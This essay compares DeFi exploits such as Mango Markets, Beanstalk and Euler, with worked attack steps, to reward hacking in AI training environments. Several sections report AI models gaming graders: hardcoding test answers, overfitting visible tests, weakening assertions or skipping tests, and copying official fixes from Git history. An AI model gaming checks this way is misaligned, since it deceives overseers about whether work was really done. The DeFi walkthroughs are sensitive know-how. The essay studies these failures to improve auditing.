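# What DeFi exploits teach about auditing incentives in AI training environments

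## What DeFi protocols and AI training environments have in common

Decentralized finance, or DeFi, consists of financial services, such as currency exchange and lending, that run as programs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep in agreement without a central operator. The programs hold users' money and pay it out by fixed rules. An AI training environment also follows fixed rules, but it awards points instead of money. An AI model attempts a task, software scores the attempt, and the training process makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Both systems use code in place of a person's judgment, and that code can reward actions its designers never wanted.

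A lot of money depends on these rules. *Price is Only the Symptom* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the losses from security incidents involving blockchain programs at about $611.3 million for 2025. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, cite a press report that the AI developer Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments within a year. The 18 people they interviewed at AI labs and environment vendors consistently named resistance to gaming as the most important mark of quality in an environment.

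### Contracts, pools and loans

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them automatically according to its own rules. *Introduction to smart contracts*, a guide on the Ethereum blockchain's website, uses Nick Szabo's comparison to a vending machine, which takes money and a selection and dispenses a snack without a clerk. By default, nobody can delete a contract or reverse a transaction with it. Contracts can also call one another, so developers build new services out of existing ones. A protocol is a set of contracts that together provide one service.

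Users interact with a contract by sending a transaction, which may combine many operations across several protocols. The blockchain carries out either all the operations in a transaction or none of them.

Uniswap, a decentralized exchange, has no order book in which buyers and sellers post offers. Its contracts keep pools of two tokens, which users supply, and a trader swaps one token for the other against the pool. Uniswap gives the pricing rule as

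x × y = k

where x and y are the amounts of the two tokens in the pool, and k must stay the same or rise with every trade. Take a pool of 100 units of some token T and 200,000 digital dollars. Here k is 20,000,000, and the ratio of the reserves puts the price of T at $2,000. A trader pays in $50,000. The dollar reserve rises to 250,000, the T reserve must therefore fall to 20,000,000 / 250,000 = 80, and the trader receives 20 T at an average of $2,500 each. The ratio now gives a price of 250,000 / 80 = $3,125. With the 0.30% fee that Uniswap describes in its older documentation, the trader would get about 19.95 T, and k would creep up to roughly 20,012,000.

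A trade that is large relative to the pool gets a bad rate and moves the price a long way. The bad rate keeps the pool from being emptied, but anyone with enough money who is willing to pay that rate can push the ratio almost anywhere for a moment.

Lending protocols deal with accounts whose owners they cannot identify or sue, and so they ordinarily lend against collateral worth more than the loan. Morpho, one such protocol, multiplies the amount of collateral by its price to get its value, and then computes a health factor:

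health factor = (collateral value × limit) / debt

The limit is below 1, say 0.8. If the health factor drops under 1, other users may liquidate the position. On Aave, another lending protocol, anyone can do this. The liquidator repays debt for the borrower and takes collateral of equal value plus a bonus, according to Aave's *Health Factor*.

A contract cannot fetch data from outside the blockchain, so it reads the price in the formula from a source called a price oracle. The oracle may be a service that writes outside market prices onto the chain, or the reserve ratio of a pool like the one above.

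Moving a pool's price takes capital, which a flash loan can supply. A flash loan requires no collateral, but the borrower must repay it within the same transaction. Aave's *Flash Loans* describes the steps. The borrower's contract requests a sum, Aave's pool transfers it, and the contract runs its code. The pool then collects the sum plus a fee, initially set at 0.05%. If it can't collect the full amount, the whole transaction reverts, undoing the loan and everything done with it. People use flash loans for ordinary purposes, such as profiting from price differences between exchanges.

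Now suppose that a lending protocol reads its price for T from the example pool and lends up to 80% of the collateral's value. An attacker owns 40 T. At $2,000 each they are worth $80,000 and should support a loan of $64,000. In one transaction the attacker

1. takes a flash loan of $50,000 and buys 20 T from the pool, which lifts the pool price to $3,125;
2. deposits the original 40 T as collateral, which the lending protocol now values at $125,000, and borrows $100,000;
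3. sells the 20 T back to the pool for $50,000 and repays the flash loan with its $25 fee.

The attacker leaves with $100,000 and abandons collateral worth $80,000. The gain is about $20,000, less a few hundred dollars in fees, and the lending protocol's depositors bear the loss. Yet every written rule held. The pool preserved k, the loan stayed within 80% of the collateral's computed value, and the flash lender was repaid.

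The mistake is old. In *So you want to use a price oracle*, the security researcher samczsun (2020) recalled describing an attack on price-dependent applications in late 2019, and complained that numerous projects had since made very similar mistakes. The most recent at the time was Harvest Finance, whose users lost $33 million. EGD Finance, a case in Wu and colleagues' collection, is especially close to the AI problem because its contract was distributing rewards. The contract divided each user's entitlement by a price read directly from a pool, so a lower price meant a larger payout. The attacker used a flash loan to lower the pool's price and then claimed an inflated reward.

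### Tasks, attempts and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an AI agent learns from scored attempts at tasks. In a training environment, the developer gives the agent a task (a written instruction) and a workspace (the files and tools it may use). A grader, which is a program or another model, scores each attempt, and that score is the reward. Barber and Denain's examples range from a code repository with a failing test to an imitation spreadsheet program, where the agent must build a pivot table and the grader compares it with a reference solution. Anthropic calls an attempt a "trial", others call it a "rollout", and many papers call the grader a "verifier".

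Most coding environments are built from the history of public software projects. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, describes the usual method. Builders find a reported issue that the project later fixed and restore the repository to a version from before the fix. They show the agent the issue but withhold tests that fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. Passing those tests is a proxy for the real aim, a correct fix.

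After the attempts are scored, the trainer adjusts the model's internal weights. Common algorithms compare many attempts at the same task, often 64 or 128. In a simple version, the trainer subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, regardless of how the attempt earned it. If 4 attempts out of 64 earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.0625. The trainer then strengthens whatever the 4 successful attempts did, with a multiplier of 0.9375, and slightly weakens what the rest did, with a multiplier of −0.0625. If all 64 get the same score, the model learns nothing from them.

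Consider a task that asks for a function computing the factorial of n, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The grader runs three tests: the inputs 3, 5 and 6 should return 6, 120 and 720. This submission passes all three:

```python
def factorial(n):
    return {3: 6, 5: 120, 6: 720}[n]
```

The code looks up three stored answers and crashes on an input of 4. This is a reward exploit, a way to earn the grader's reward without doing the intended task. If the agent can see the tests and writes this code even once in its 64 attempts, the update makes it more likely next time, exactly as it would for a genuine solution.

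*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) defines the dangerous event as A(c) = 1 and T(c) = 0, meaning that the grader accepts the output c even though c is wrong. Ray also ran a simple search procedure, which kept high-scoring answer templates and varied them, against a deliberately faulty arithmetic grader. The average reward ended at 0.967, but a stricter grader accepted only 15.4% of the same outputs. Because this was a toy setting with a fixed set of templates, it provides little evidence about how often large models exploit faulty graders.

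AI models do this in practice, though. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists "visible-test overfitting" among the behaviors of coding agents, meaning that they write code that branches on sample inputs, expected strings or the names of test files. In one case, an agent working on the Carbon software library shaped its logic around the configuration of a visible test. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner experiment in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. They gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule separating them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Their initial grader checked only whether the answer put the listed trains in the right group. Some models then listed the eastbound trains by name, which is another form of the factorial trick. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini did so 0 times at low reasoning effort, 32 times at medium and 84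 times at high.

To find the cause, Helff and colleagues trained two identical models, changing only the grader. One grader checked the labels as before. The other renamed the trains first, so that a genuine rule still worked but a list of names did not. Midway through training, the model with the label-checking grader began to earn more reward than it would have earned after renaming, and the gap kept widening. For the model trained with renaming, the gap stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the label-checking grader caused the shortcut, although it comes from a single family of logic puzzles.

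A wrong program can pass its tests without being an exploit. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which evaluates models with both visible and hidden tests, cautions that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is not in itself evidence of gaming. An honest attempt at a factorial function that mishandles an input of 0 would produce the same pattern.

### Two definitions of a flaw

Wu and colleagues and a group working on AI environments have each written down what makes such a system exploitable. In the version of Wu and colleagues, which they use to sort real attacks by cause, f is an economically sensitive operation such as borrowing, and τ is a sequence of actions that an adversary could feasibly carry out. A protocol is vulnerable if some τ exists for which

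Commit_f(τ) ∧ ¬Φ_f(Γ) ∧ Δ_f(τ, τ*) > ε_f

The first term means the operation goes through and the blockchain records its result. In the second, Γ is the operation's context: the values it reads, the constraints on it and the state it leaves behind. Φ is the economic-integrity condition that the context should satisfy, and ¬ means that it does not. The third term requires the outcome to differ by more than a threshold ε from that of τ*, the same intended operation in the same external conditions but with integrity intact. In the lending example, the loan commits, and the condition "the price reflects what T is worth" fails. An honest loan would have been $64,000 and the attacker got $100,000, so the difference, Δ, is $36,000.

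*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong et al., 2026) divides an environment into four parts: the instruction I, the runtime R in which the agent works, the grader V, and a specification O of which output files reach the grader. It calls the grader hackable if an agent can reach the target reward without satisfying I. The paper's automated repair method may change R, V and O, but never I. In the factorial task, I is the request for a function that computes factorials, V is the three tests, and the lookup table reaches full reward without satisfying I.

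In the two definitions, the symbols Φ and I both refer to something the designers intended that the running code does not contain. The lending contract would have refused the loan if it had fully checked whether the price was fair, and the lookup table would have failed if the three tests had captured all of "compute the factorial". Running the code and seeing what it accepts can't settle whether a flaw exists, because acceptance is part of the definition of the flaw. That also takes a judgment about what the designers intended. To make it, Wu and colleagues had two researchers read each case independently and argue out their disagreements, while Zeng and colleagues, in an audit of existing benchmarks, used a language model as judge and had humans audit it.

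Wu and colleagues' definition requires material harm, and to measure that harm, someone must specify what the honest outcome would have been. Zeng and colleagues' definition requires only the instruction and the reward, with no minimum level of harm. Under this definition, a lookup table for factorials makes the grader hackable even though it harms nobody.

Many DeFi losses fall outside both definitions. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues' 2022 survey, *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), covers 181 incidents between April 2018 and April 2022, when losses totaled at least $3.24 billion. It separates coding mistakes and protocol design flaws from failures in the services around a protocol, including stolen private keys, backdoors and phishing. A thief who signs with a stolen key gets exactly what the contract would have given the rightful owner. The contract's rules worked, and better incentives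 would not have helped, so people who audit rewards can learn little from these cases.

*The Verification Horizon* records agents that weaken test assertions or mark tests to be skipped. Where the workspace lets the agent write to those files and the grader then uses them, this is a failure of the rules, because the environment permits the action and the reward favors it. It is not a break-in, though it may look like one here too.

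### Where the two fields differ

The attacker in DeFi is an outsider who wants the money and looks for a way to get it. In training, the model that the developer is trying to improve does the searching, and it doesn't need a plan. One of its many varied attempts may happen to find an exploit, and the training update then makes the model more likely to repeat it. The resulting damage is a change in the model's disposition, rather than a loss of funds as in DeFi.

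A failed attack usually costs a DeFi attacker little. Zhou and colleagues point out that an attacker can rehearse on a private copy of the blockchain's state before sending anything, and a flash-loan attack that falls short reverts. Attacks that span several transactions are riskier. According to *SoK* (2021), an earlier survey with the same short title, the attacker then has upfront costs, may fail, and may misjudge how the market will respond. In AI training, each attempt uses computing time that the developer pays for, so the developer funds the search for holes in its own grader every time it trains. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* projects 500,000 tokens (word fragments) per attempt at $15 per million, which comes to $7.50 an attempt and $480 for a group of 64, or $2,400 if developers reuse the task five times. Mechanize sells environments and has an interest in making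 cheap ones look wasteful, so these figures are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

DeFi attackers and auditors read the same public code, but training environments are mostly private. Barber and Denain describe a largely private market in which a lab pays roughly four to five times as much for exclusive use of an environment. This secrecy hinders outside auditors more than it prevents exploits, because a learner, as Ray notes, needs only repeated reward feedback, not the grader's source code. In the benchmark audit by Zeng and colleagues, three leading models asked to cheat found exploits in 409 of 1,860 tasks without seeing that code.

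A drained pool shows up in public balances as soon as the transaction goes through. Defenders sometimes have some time to step in even earlier, because 56% of the attacks that Zhou and colleagues examined took more than one transaction. A misdirected reward, by contrast, can stay hidden for months. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. While training a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, the company unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. Staff first clearly saw the pattern in November 2025, when use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, but they did not find it alarming. They traced it to the reward only some months later, with GPT-5.4. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", but the habit had also spread to responses without that personality.

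The last difference is that a training environment is easy to repair, while some DeFi protocols are not. Nobody can upgrade or pause Uniswap's core contracts or reverse a trade on them. Other protocols give their operators such powers, which can help in an emergency but also create risk. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that during early experiments models copied existing solutions from their workspaces, in one case by looking up the official fix with the version-control tool Git. The developers removed the revealing history, leftover build files and duplicate source directories. They also isolated and restored the test files so that an agent's edits could not affect the score.

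Fixing an environment does not fix a model that has already trained in it. OpenAI removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. When employees tried that model in Codex, the company's coding agent, it was mentioning goblins again, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to curb this.

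## Mango Markets and Beanstalk in 2022: attacks the code accepted as valid

In 2022 the DeFi protocols Mango Markets and Beanstalk lost about $110 million and $182 million to people who used functions open to every user. The contracts did what their code specified, and nobody stole a key or broke into a server. The attacks exploited a price at Mango and a vote at Beanstalk. The Mango case went to a criminal court, which had to decide whether a trader who does only what the code permits can commit fraud.

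### Mango Markets

Mango Markets was an exchange and lender on the Solana blockchain. Users deposited cryptocurrency and could borrow against the total value of their accounts. Mango had its own token, MNGO, which traded so thinly that a modest order could move its price sharply.

Users could bet on MNGO without owning it by trading perpetual futures, which are contracts with no end date in which one side gains when the price rises and the other loses the same amount. Someone who buys N contracts at price P₀ has a paper gain of N × (P − P₀) once the price reaches P, and Mango counted that gain as collateral.

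On October 11, 2022, a trader named Avraham Eisenberg put these rules together. In round figures from the court filings, he

1. placed about $5 million in each of two Mango accounts;
2. sold more than 400 million MNGO perpetuals from one account to the other, at about 4 cents each;
3. bought MNGO on three other exchanges, whose prices fed Mango's oracle, until the token had risen roughly thirteenfold, to about 50 cents, in under an hour;
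4. borrowed about $110 million in other cryptocurrencies against the buying account's paper gain, and withdrew it.

The paper gain in step 4 was at least 400 million × ($0.50 − $0.04) = $184 million. Trading with himself let Eisenberg build a position of this size without finding a seller, and at no overall risk, because one account would gain whatever the other lost on the contracts. But the selling account owed the $184 million and had only $5 million. When the buying stopped, the price fell back, the paper gain vanished, and Mango's depositors bore the loss. Eisenberg later returned about $67 million under a settlement that MNGO holders had voted to approve.

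The oracle accurately reported that MNGO was trading at around 50 cents, in small amounts, and Eisenberg paid real money for it. Mango's formula then multiplied that price by 400 million, as though there were buyers for the whole quantity. It also relied on the assumption that nobody who stood to gain from the price could afford to set it, which fails in much the same way for graders that agents learn to influence.

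### How an inflated price becomes a loan

A smaller case shows where the profit comes from. A pool holds 1,000 tokens and $100,000, so its price is $100 per token and the product of its two reserves is 100,000,000. Ignoring fees, a trade leaves that product unchanged. When a trader pays in $100,000, the pool has $200,000 and keeps 100,000,000 / 200,000 = 500 tokens. The trader receives the other 500 at an average of $200 each, and the pool price rises to 200,000 / 500 = $400.

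A lender that uses this price and lends 75% of collateral value will value the 500 tokens at $200,000 and lend $150,000 against them. The trader never repays the loan and makes $50,000. Unlike the attacker in the previous section's example, who already owned the collateral, this trader starts with no tokens, and needs no money either if the first $100,000 is a flash loan.

The lender can lose more than the attacker gains. Suppose the token still sells for $100 elsewhere. Other traders will buy 500 tokens there for $50,000 and sell them into the pool for $100,000, which returns the pool to its original state. The lender then holds collateral worth $50,000 against a loan of $150,000. It has lost $100,000, half to the attacker and half to traders who only corrected the price.

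In general, let the trader pay in *a* times the pool's dollar reserve Y, and let the lender lend a share L of the collateral's value. The trader receives a/(1 + a) of the tokens, and the pool price rises by a factor of (1 + a)². If the trader deposits every token as collateral, then

profit = aY × [L(1 + a) − 1]

With a = 1 and L = 0.75, this gives a profit of half of Y, the $50,000 above. The trader breaks even at a = 1/L − 1, here one third of the pool's dollars, and loses money by paying in less. Above that point, the profit grows faster than the amount paid in, because the price rises with the square of 1 + a. Paying in $200,000 instead of $100,000 raises the profit from $50,000 to $250,000, if the lender has enough to lend.

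A stricter lending limit therefore offers less protection than it seems to. At L = 0.5, the trader breaks even at a = 1 and profits beyond that, which is easy to reach with a flash loan. A cap on total lending against the token limits the damage, but the attack can still be profitable because the trader can deposit a few tokens at the inflated price and recover most of the outlay by selling the rest back to the pool. The lender needs a price that the borrower can't move so cheaply.

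### Beanstalk

Beanstalk issued a digital coin, the bean, designed to trade at $1. People who deposited beans or certain related assets received votes on changes to the protocol, in proportion to their deposits. A proposal could include code that ran with full authority over Beanstalk's assets. Ordinary proposals took about a week, but an emergency procedure allowed a proposal to take effect after one day if two thirds of the votes supported it.

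On April 16, 2022, an attacker submitted a proposal whose code would send Beanstalk's assets to the attacker. The next day, in a single transaction, the attacker

1. borrowed about $1 billion in flash loans;
2. exchanged the money for assets that Beanstalk accepted and deposited them, which brought more than two thirds of all votes;
3. invoked the emergency procedure and passed the proposal, which handed over the protocol's assets, including the attacker's own deposit;
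4. repaid the loans and kept nearly $80 million.

The estimate of $182 million for the total loss includes the value of Beanstalk's own coin, which collapsed.

No price was false here. The attacker really did deposit assets worth about $1 billion, and the contract counted the votes correctly. The rule rested on an unstated assumption about what a vote costs to hold, which a rough formula makes visible:

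cost of voting power = capital × (interest rate × time held + share of value lost while holding it)

Someone who keeps $1 billion in a protocol for a year gives up $50 million in interest at 5%, and could lose the whole billion if the protocol fails, so they have a strong reason to vote against emptying it. With a flash loan, the voter holds the money for only one transaction. The fee is less than 0.1%, or under $1 million, and the voter loses nothing when the protocol collapses because the deposit has already been withdrawn. Beanstalk's code measured how much each voter had deposited but didn't check that the deposit would stay there after the vote, although the protocol's safety depended on it.

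The required one-day delay did not help much either. It gave honest holders time to read the proposal, but the votes that passed it did not exist until the last moment. The lending protocol Compound already guarded against this by counting votes according to balances at an earlier point in the blockchain's history, which a flash loan can't change.

### Can a permitted trade be fraud?

Eisenberg identified himself within days. He argued then and at trial that he had used Mango as its developers designed it, and that if they had not foreseen the results of their settings, that was their mistake. *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, a report from the cryptocurrency news site DL News, quotes him calling the episode a "successful and legal trading strategy".

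Prosecutors called it old-fashioned fraud and market manipulation that happened to take place on a blockchain. They charged Eisenberg in January 2023, and in April 2024 a New York jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities market manipulation and wire fraud. The U.S. Department of Justice called the case its first "Cryptocurrency Open-Market Manipulation Case". Open-market manipulation is done through trading alone, without any alleged false statement. Such cases are hard to bring, according to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), a law firm's review of three recent decisions. Prosecutors have often tried to get around this by arguing that the trading itself was an implied misrepresentation.

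In May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, set the verdict aside. He vacated the convictions on the two commodities charges because he found that prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place. Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico, and the evidence did not tie the offenses closely enough to the Manhattan district where he was tried. The judge did not decide that the trades were lawful, and a ruling of this kind does not ordinarily prevent a new trial in the right district.

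The judge went further on the wire fraud charge and acquitted Eisenberg. Wire fraud requires deception, and the judge found no false statement. Mango had no terms of service, and no evidence at trial showed that it asked users to promise repayment. The site had a button labeled "borrow", but the judge thought it could as easily have been labeled "access collateral". Prosecutors had argued that by pressing the button, Eisenberg gave the impression that his collateral was valuable. The judge answered that Mango measured the collateral's value automatically, so Eisenberg had not misrepresented it.

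The government appealed, which it can do after a guilty verdict because success would only restore the jury's decision. According to DL News, the government argues in its December 22, 2025 brief that "borrow" plainly implies an intention to repay, and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep a minimum health ratio until they had repaid the loan. It also argues that fraud needs no written contract, and that the judge gave too much weight to the unusual setting, since banks also use programs to approve loans. No ruling on the appeal had been reported by early December 2026. Eisenberg was already serving a separate four-year sentence for possession of child sexual abuse material, which investigators discovered when they arrested him.

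The legal argument rests on the slogan "code is law", which DL News defines as the theory that any activity on blockchain software is permissible if it follows the logic of the underlying code.

The best argument for this view is that people should have notice of the rules they are held to. Everyone can read a protocol's rules before putting money in, and the same rules bind everyone. If unwritten intentions also count, someone has to say after the fact what they were, and the designers will be tempted to call every loss unintended. A criminal conviction should rest on a rule the defendant could have known about, and Mango published very few. It can also be hard to say what sets the wrongdoer apart. In the pool example above, the traders who sold tokens at the inflated price made $50,000, as much as the attacker did, and the pool's code treated both the same way.

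The view that whatever the code accepts is permitted implies that a program can't contain a mistake that matters, which nobody who deposits money believes. Users consent to a lending service as they understand it, and few could list what its contracts would accept in an extreme case. Mango's operators didn't treat the code as final either. According to the government's brief, people could change or pause the platform, and did so in response to Eisenberg. Ordinary markets also offer little support for this view, because an exchange's system usually accepts a manipulator's orders too.

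In a later case, prosecutors accused two brothers, James and Anton Peraire-Bueno, of stealing about $25 million from cryptocurrency traders by exploiting their trading bots. Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025) reports that the jury could not agree after three weeks of technical evidence and three days of deliberation. Prosecutors sought a retrial. At a hearing the following year, James's lawyer compared him with Eisenberg, arguing that both men had taken advantage of a design flaw and deserved acquittal, according to DL News' *MEV bros point to Eisenberg acquittal in high-stakes hearing*.

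The exchange Uranium Finance ran pools with a constant-product rule like Uniswap's, but its check on the product was off by a factor of 100, so a trader could take out nearly everything for almost nothing. Law360's *No Hack Involved In Alleged $53M Crypto Heist, Judge Hears* reports that the man accused of doing so told a judge in July 2026 that he had done nothing malicious with the exchange's code. His lawyers later argued that he had not even damaged the exchange, which Law360's *Uranium Heist Didn't 'Damage' Crypto Exchange, Jury Hears* describes as aimed at the central charge of computer fraud. Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist* reports that the jury convicted him of fraud and money laundering in October after about two hours.

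One jury's verdict does not settle the question for other courts, and computer fraud has different elements from wire fraud. Still, American law offers little support for the claim that "code is law." Even the Eisenberg acquittal rested on the absence of a false statement or a broken promise, so a protocol with clear written terms might well have a stronger case.

In AI training, on the other hand, the slogan "code is law" is almost literally true. The update reinforces whatever the grader accepted, and no judge can set it aside because the attempt violated the instruction. The instruction is still worth writing carefully, because a reviewer would need it to show that an accepted attempt was not legitimate. Mango had no terms of service that could have served this purpose.

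### Four kinds of cause

Mango is easy to file under "price manipulation", the usual name for attacks of this family. Wu and colleagues, writing in November 2026, think the name has misled people who build defenses. They collected 276 real attacks from October 2020 to March 2026, with losses of about $524 million. They added 91 flaws that auditors had found before anyone exploited them, all from Code4rena, a platform where reviewers compete to find flaws in contracts. They then sorted the 367 cases by the assumption that had failed, without a list of categories fixed in advance. The result was eleven types of cause in four categories. Adding up the counts for each type gives these totals:

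| Category | What the protocol wrongly relied on | Attacks | Audit findings |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Price-source trust | The price it reads is fair, current and hard to manipulate | 93 | 39 |
| Internal accounting | Shares, positions and rewards match the assets behind them | 54 | 31 |
| Pool and liquidity state | A pool's balances and records change only in the intended ways | 101 | 5 |
| Execution-time protection | Trades have enforced limits, and checks use up-to-date values | 28 | 16 |

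Mango fits the first category. The other three are less familiar, and in them the price may be accurate, or may be wrong only because of an earlier fault.

Onyx, a lending protocol, is an example of bad accounting. Its depositors received claim tokens, and the contract valued each token by dividing the assets in the market by the number of tokens. Suppose 100 tokens are backed by $100, so each is worth $1. If someone sends the contract $900 without receiving tokens for it, each token counts as $10 of collateral, even though the market price of the underlying asset has not moved. The attacker on Onyx used tokens overvalued in this way to borrow more than the collateral should have allowed.

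The XDK attack of February 2026 corrupted a pool instead. A pool contract of this type keeps a record of its reserves alongside the actual balance. One function, `sync`, sets the record equal to the balance, and another, `skim`, pays out any balance above the record. XDK's own token code contained a "recycle" step that ran whenever someone sold XDK, and removed some XDK from the pool without removing any of the other token, GPC. With made-up numbers, one round of the attack goes as follows:

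1. The pool holds 1,000 XDK, and its record also shows 1,000. The attacker starts to sell 50.
2. The recycle step takes 40 XDK out of the pool, and `sync` lowers the record to 960.
3. The attacker's 50 XDK arrive, which brings the balance to 1,010.
4. The attacker calls `skim` and gets the surplus of 50 back.

The attacker has lost nothing, but the pool has 40 less XDK and the same amount of GPC, which raises the price of XDK in GPC. The real attacker bought XDK with a flash loan, repeated the round many times, and then sold at the distorted price. No oracle was involved, so a better one would not have prevented the attack, even though an observer would have seen the price rise sharply.

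For the last category, Wu and colleagues cite Kashi, a lending contract that checked a borrower's solvency before updating the exchange rate. A loan could therefore pass the check even if it would have failed at the new rate.

The eleven types do not cover every case this kind of reasoning could apply to. None is about voting, so Beanstalk, where the attacker manipulated a share of votes, does not clearly fit any of them.

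### Why detectors miss half the attacks

Wu and colleagues also tested five software tools that search for such flaws. They ran the tools on the 276 attacks and, where possible, counted false alarms on 441 well-regarded DeFi applications.

| Tool | What it examines | Attacks found, of 276 | False alarms, of 441 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| SmartCat | Compiled code of the attacker's contracts | 139 | no result |
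| GPTScan | Source code, using rules and then a language model | 134 | 54 |
| DeFiTainter | Compiled code of the protocol | 96 | 7 |
| PMDetector | Source code, using data paths and then a language model | 87 | 13 |
| DeFiRanger | Completed transactions | 69 | 0 |

SmartCat's 139 is the best result, at 50.4%, but it overstates how much the tool would help auditors. SmartCat examines the contract an attacker writes to carry out the attack, and the researchers supplied those contracts. A reviewer checking a protocol before launch has no such contract. Among the tools that examine only the protocol, GPTScan did best, at 48.6%, and it raised a false alarm on about one in eight sound applications. However, SmartCat and GPTScan each failed to complete the analysis in 36 cases, GPTScan because the source code was unpublished. Excluding those cases would raise their rates to about 58% and 56%.

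Two other tools, DeFort and DeFiScope, have published detection rates of 52.6% and 80.0%. These rates are not comparable with the ones in the table because Wu and colleagues could not run the tools on the full collection and took the figures from the original papers.

Some tools detect attacks by analyzing transactions. DeFiRanger reconstructs who paid whom and compares the result with known attack patterns, while DeFort checks for abnormal prices and attacker profits. But an attacker who inflates a claim, as on Onyx, may produce only transfers that look legitimate, and the gain may first appear as extra collateral. These tools also need a transaction to examine. Defenders can sometimes see one before it is processed, but attackers can prevent this by sending it through a private channel.

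Tools that read a protocol's code in advance also miss some attacks. DeFiTainter and PMDetector trace whether a value that an outsider can influence reaches a sensitive operation, and their builders had to specify which operations count as sensitive. In an attack on a protocol called MetaLend, the attacker inflated an internal exchange rate by forcing the cryptocurrency ether into a contract, then borrowed against the inflated value. DeFiTainter missed it because the sensitive point was a rate in the contract's accounts rather than a conventional token transfer. SmartCat also missed it, since its patterns mostly describe behavior on exchanges. PMDetector missed the flaw in LUME, a token with a public function that let any caller destroy the pool's tokens. The tool did not classify the line that reduced the balance as sensitive, so it never passed the function to its language model.

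GPTScan's failure on a token sale by a project called WSM is the most instructive of these. The sale contract took its price directly from an exchange, a textbook mistake that GPTScan's language model might well have recognized. But GPTScan first filters functions by name and keyword. It extracted 13 functions from the contract, and the faulty one, `fetchPrice`, did not match the rule for price manipulation, so GPTScan never passed it to the language model. In both tools, the model checks only what a cruder filter lets through. An audit of training environments would have the same weakness if it sent a model only the attempts that matched known cheats.

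The detection rates by cause fit this explanation. SmartCat caught 74.2% of attacks in which a token's own code altered a pool's balance, but 38.5% of those that, like Onyx, broke the link between claims and the assets behind them. GPTScan could analyze seven cases in which a protocol misvalued a composite asset or position, and it caught only one. The samples are small for the rarer types, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but both tools do worse on accounting specific to one protocol.

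The sets of attacks researchers use to test their tools make the problem harder to see. Two types, direct use of a pool's price and token code that alters a pool, make up 80.5% of the cases in DeFiRanger's test set and 47.9% in PMDetector's. A tool can score well on such a set and still be poor at detecting other types. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their own collection has a milder version of this bias, because publicly documented attacks tend to be of well-understood kinds.

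Loosening the patterns would catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms. Of GPTScan's 54 false alarms, 16 came from ignoring who was allowed to call a function or on whose behalf, and another 11 came from mistaking a protocol's internal liquidity operations for unprotected trades by users. In each case the suspicious code was there, but the attack was not possible. To distinguish such cases from real vulnerabilities, Wu and colleagues recommend using language models earlier to identify the economic conditions a protocol depends on, then simulating whether an attacker could break them.

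## Euler Finance in 2023: a flaw added by a later change

On March 13, 2023, an attacker took about $197 million from Euler, a lending protocol on Ethereum. Several security firms had audited Euler, and it had come through more than a year of turbulent markets. The attacker used a function that the developers had added after launch, eight months before the attack, to finish fixing a much smaller bug. The attack did not involve manipulating a price, as at Mango, or a vote, as at Beanstalk.

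### Deposits, debts and the health check

Euler tracked each account's deposits and debts with two kinds of token. Someone who deposited DAI, a coin meant to trade at $1, received eDAI, a claim on the pool that gained value with interest. Someone who borrowed DAI received dDAI, which recorded the debt. A function called `mint` created both at once, giving an account a new deposit and an equal debt without moving any DAI. In an example from Euler's documentation, a user deposits $1,000, mints $5,000, and then has $6,000 in deposits and $5,000 in debt. The user could have reached the same position by repeatedly borrowing and redepositing.

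Euler's health factor limited debt to 95% of collateral for users who borrowed against deposits of the same asset, according to the security firm Veridise. An account that deposits E and mints M therefore passes if 0.95 × (E + M) ≥ M, so M can be up to 19 times E.

Functions that could weaken an account, such as those for withdrawing, borrowing or transferring deposits, called `checkLiquidity`, which reverted the transaction if the account's health factor had dropped below 1. Users could postpone the check while combining several actions in one transaction, but it still ran at the end.

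An account's health factor could also fall below 1 because prices moved or interest built up. Any other account could then liquidate it, taking over some of its debt along with deposits worth more than that debt. Aave and Compound gave liquidators a fixed discount, typically 5% to 10%. Euler's discount grew with the shortfall, on the theory that competing liquidators would act as soon as it covered their costs. The discount was roughly 1 minus the health factor, so 2% at a health factor of 0.98, up to a maximum of 20%. If the health factor was only slightly below 1, a liquidator could take just enough to bring it back above 1 with a margin, but if it was far below 1, the liquidator could take all of the account's deposits.

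### How the attacker profited from insolvency

Suppose that the attacker controls two accounts, A and B, and ignore fees and interest.

1. A deposits $10 from a flash loan and mints $100. It has $110 in deposits and $100 in debt, for a health factor of 0.95 × 110 / 100 = 1.045.
2. A donates $30 of its deposits to Euler's reserves, a fund for absorbing bad debts. That leaves $80 against $100, and the health factor falls to 0.76. The donation function, `donateToReserves`, does not call `checkLiquidity`, so the transaction continues.
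3. B liquidates A. The shortfall of 0.24 earns the maximum discount of 20%, so B takes all $80 of the deposits and only $64 of the debt.
4. B cancels the $64 of debt against its deposits, withdraws the remaining $16 and repays the $10 flash loan.

The attacker keeps $6. A has no deposits left and owes $36, which nobody will pay.

The two accounts began with $10 between them and gave away $30, which left a combined balance of −$20 (B's $16 minus A's $36). An owner liable for both accounts would never have made the donation. But a DeFi lender can't collect from A's owner, so the attacker kept B and abandoned A, as Eisenberg had abandoned his losing account at Mango.

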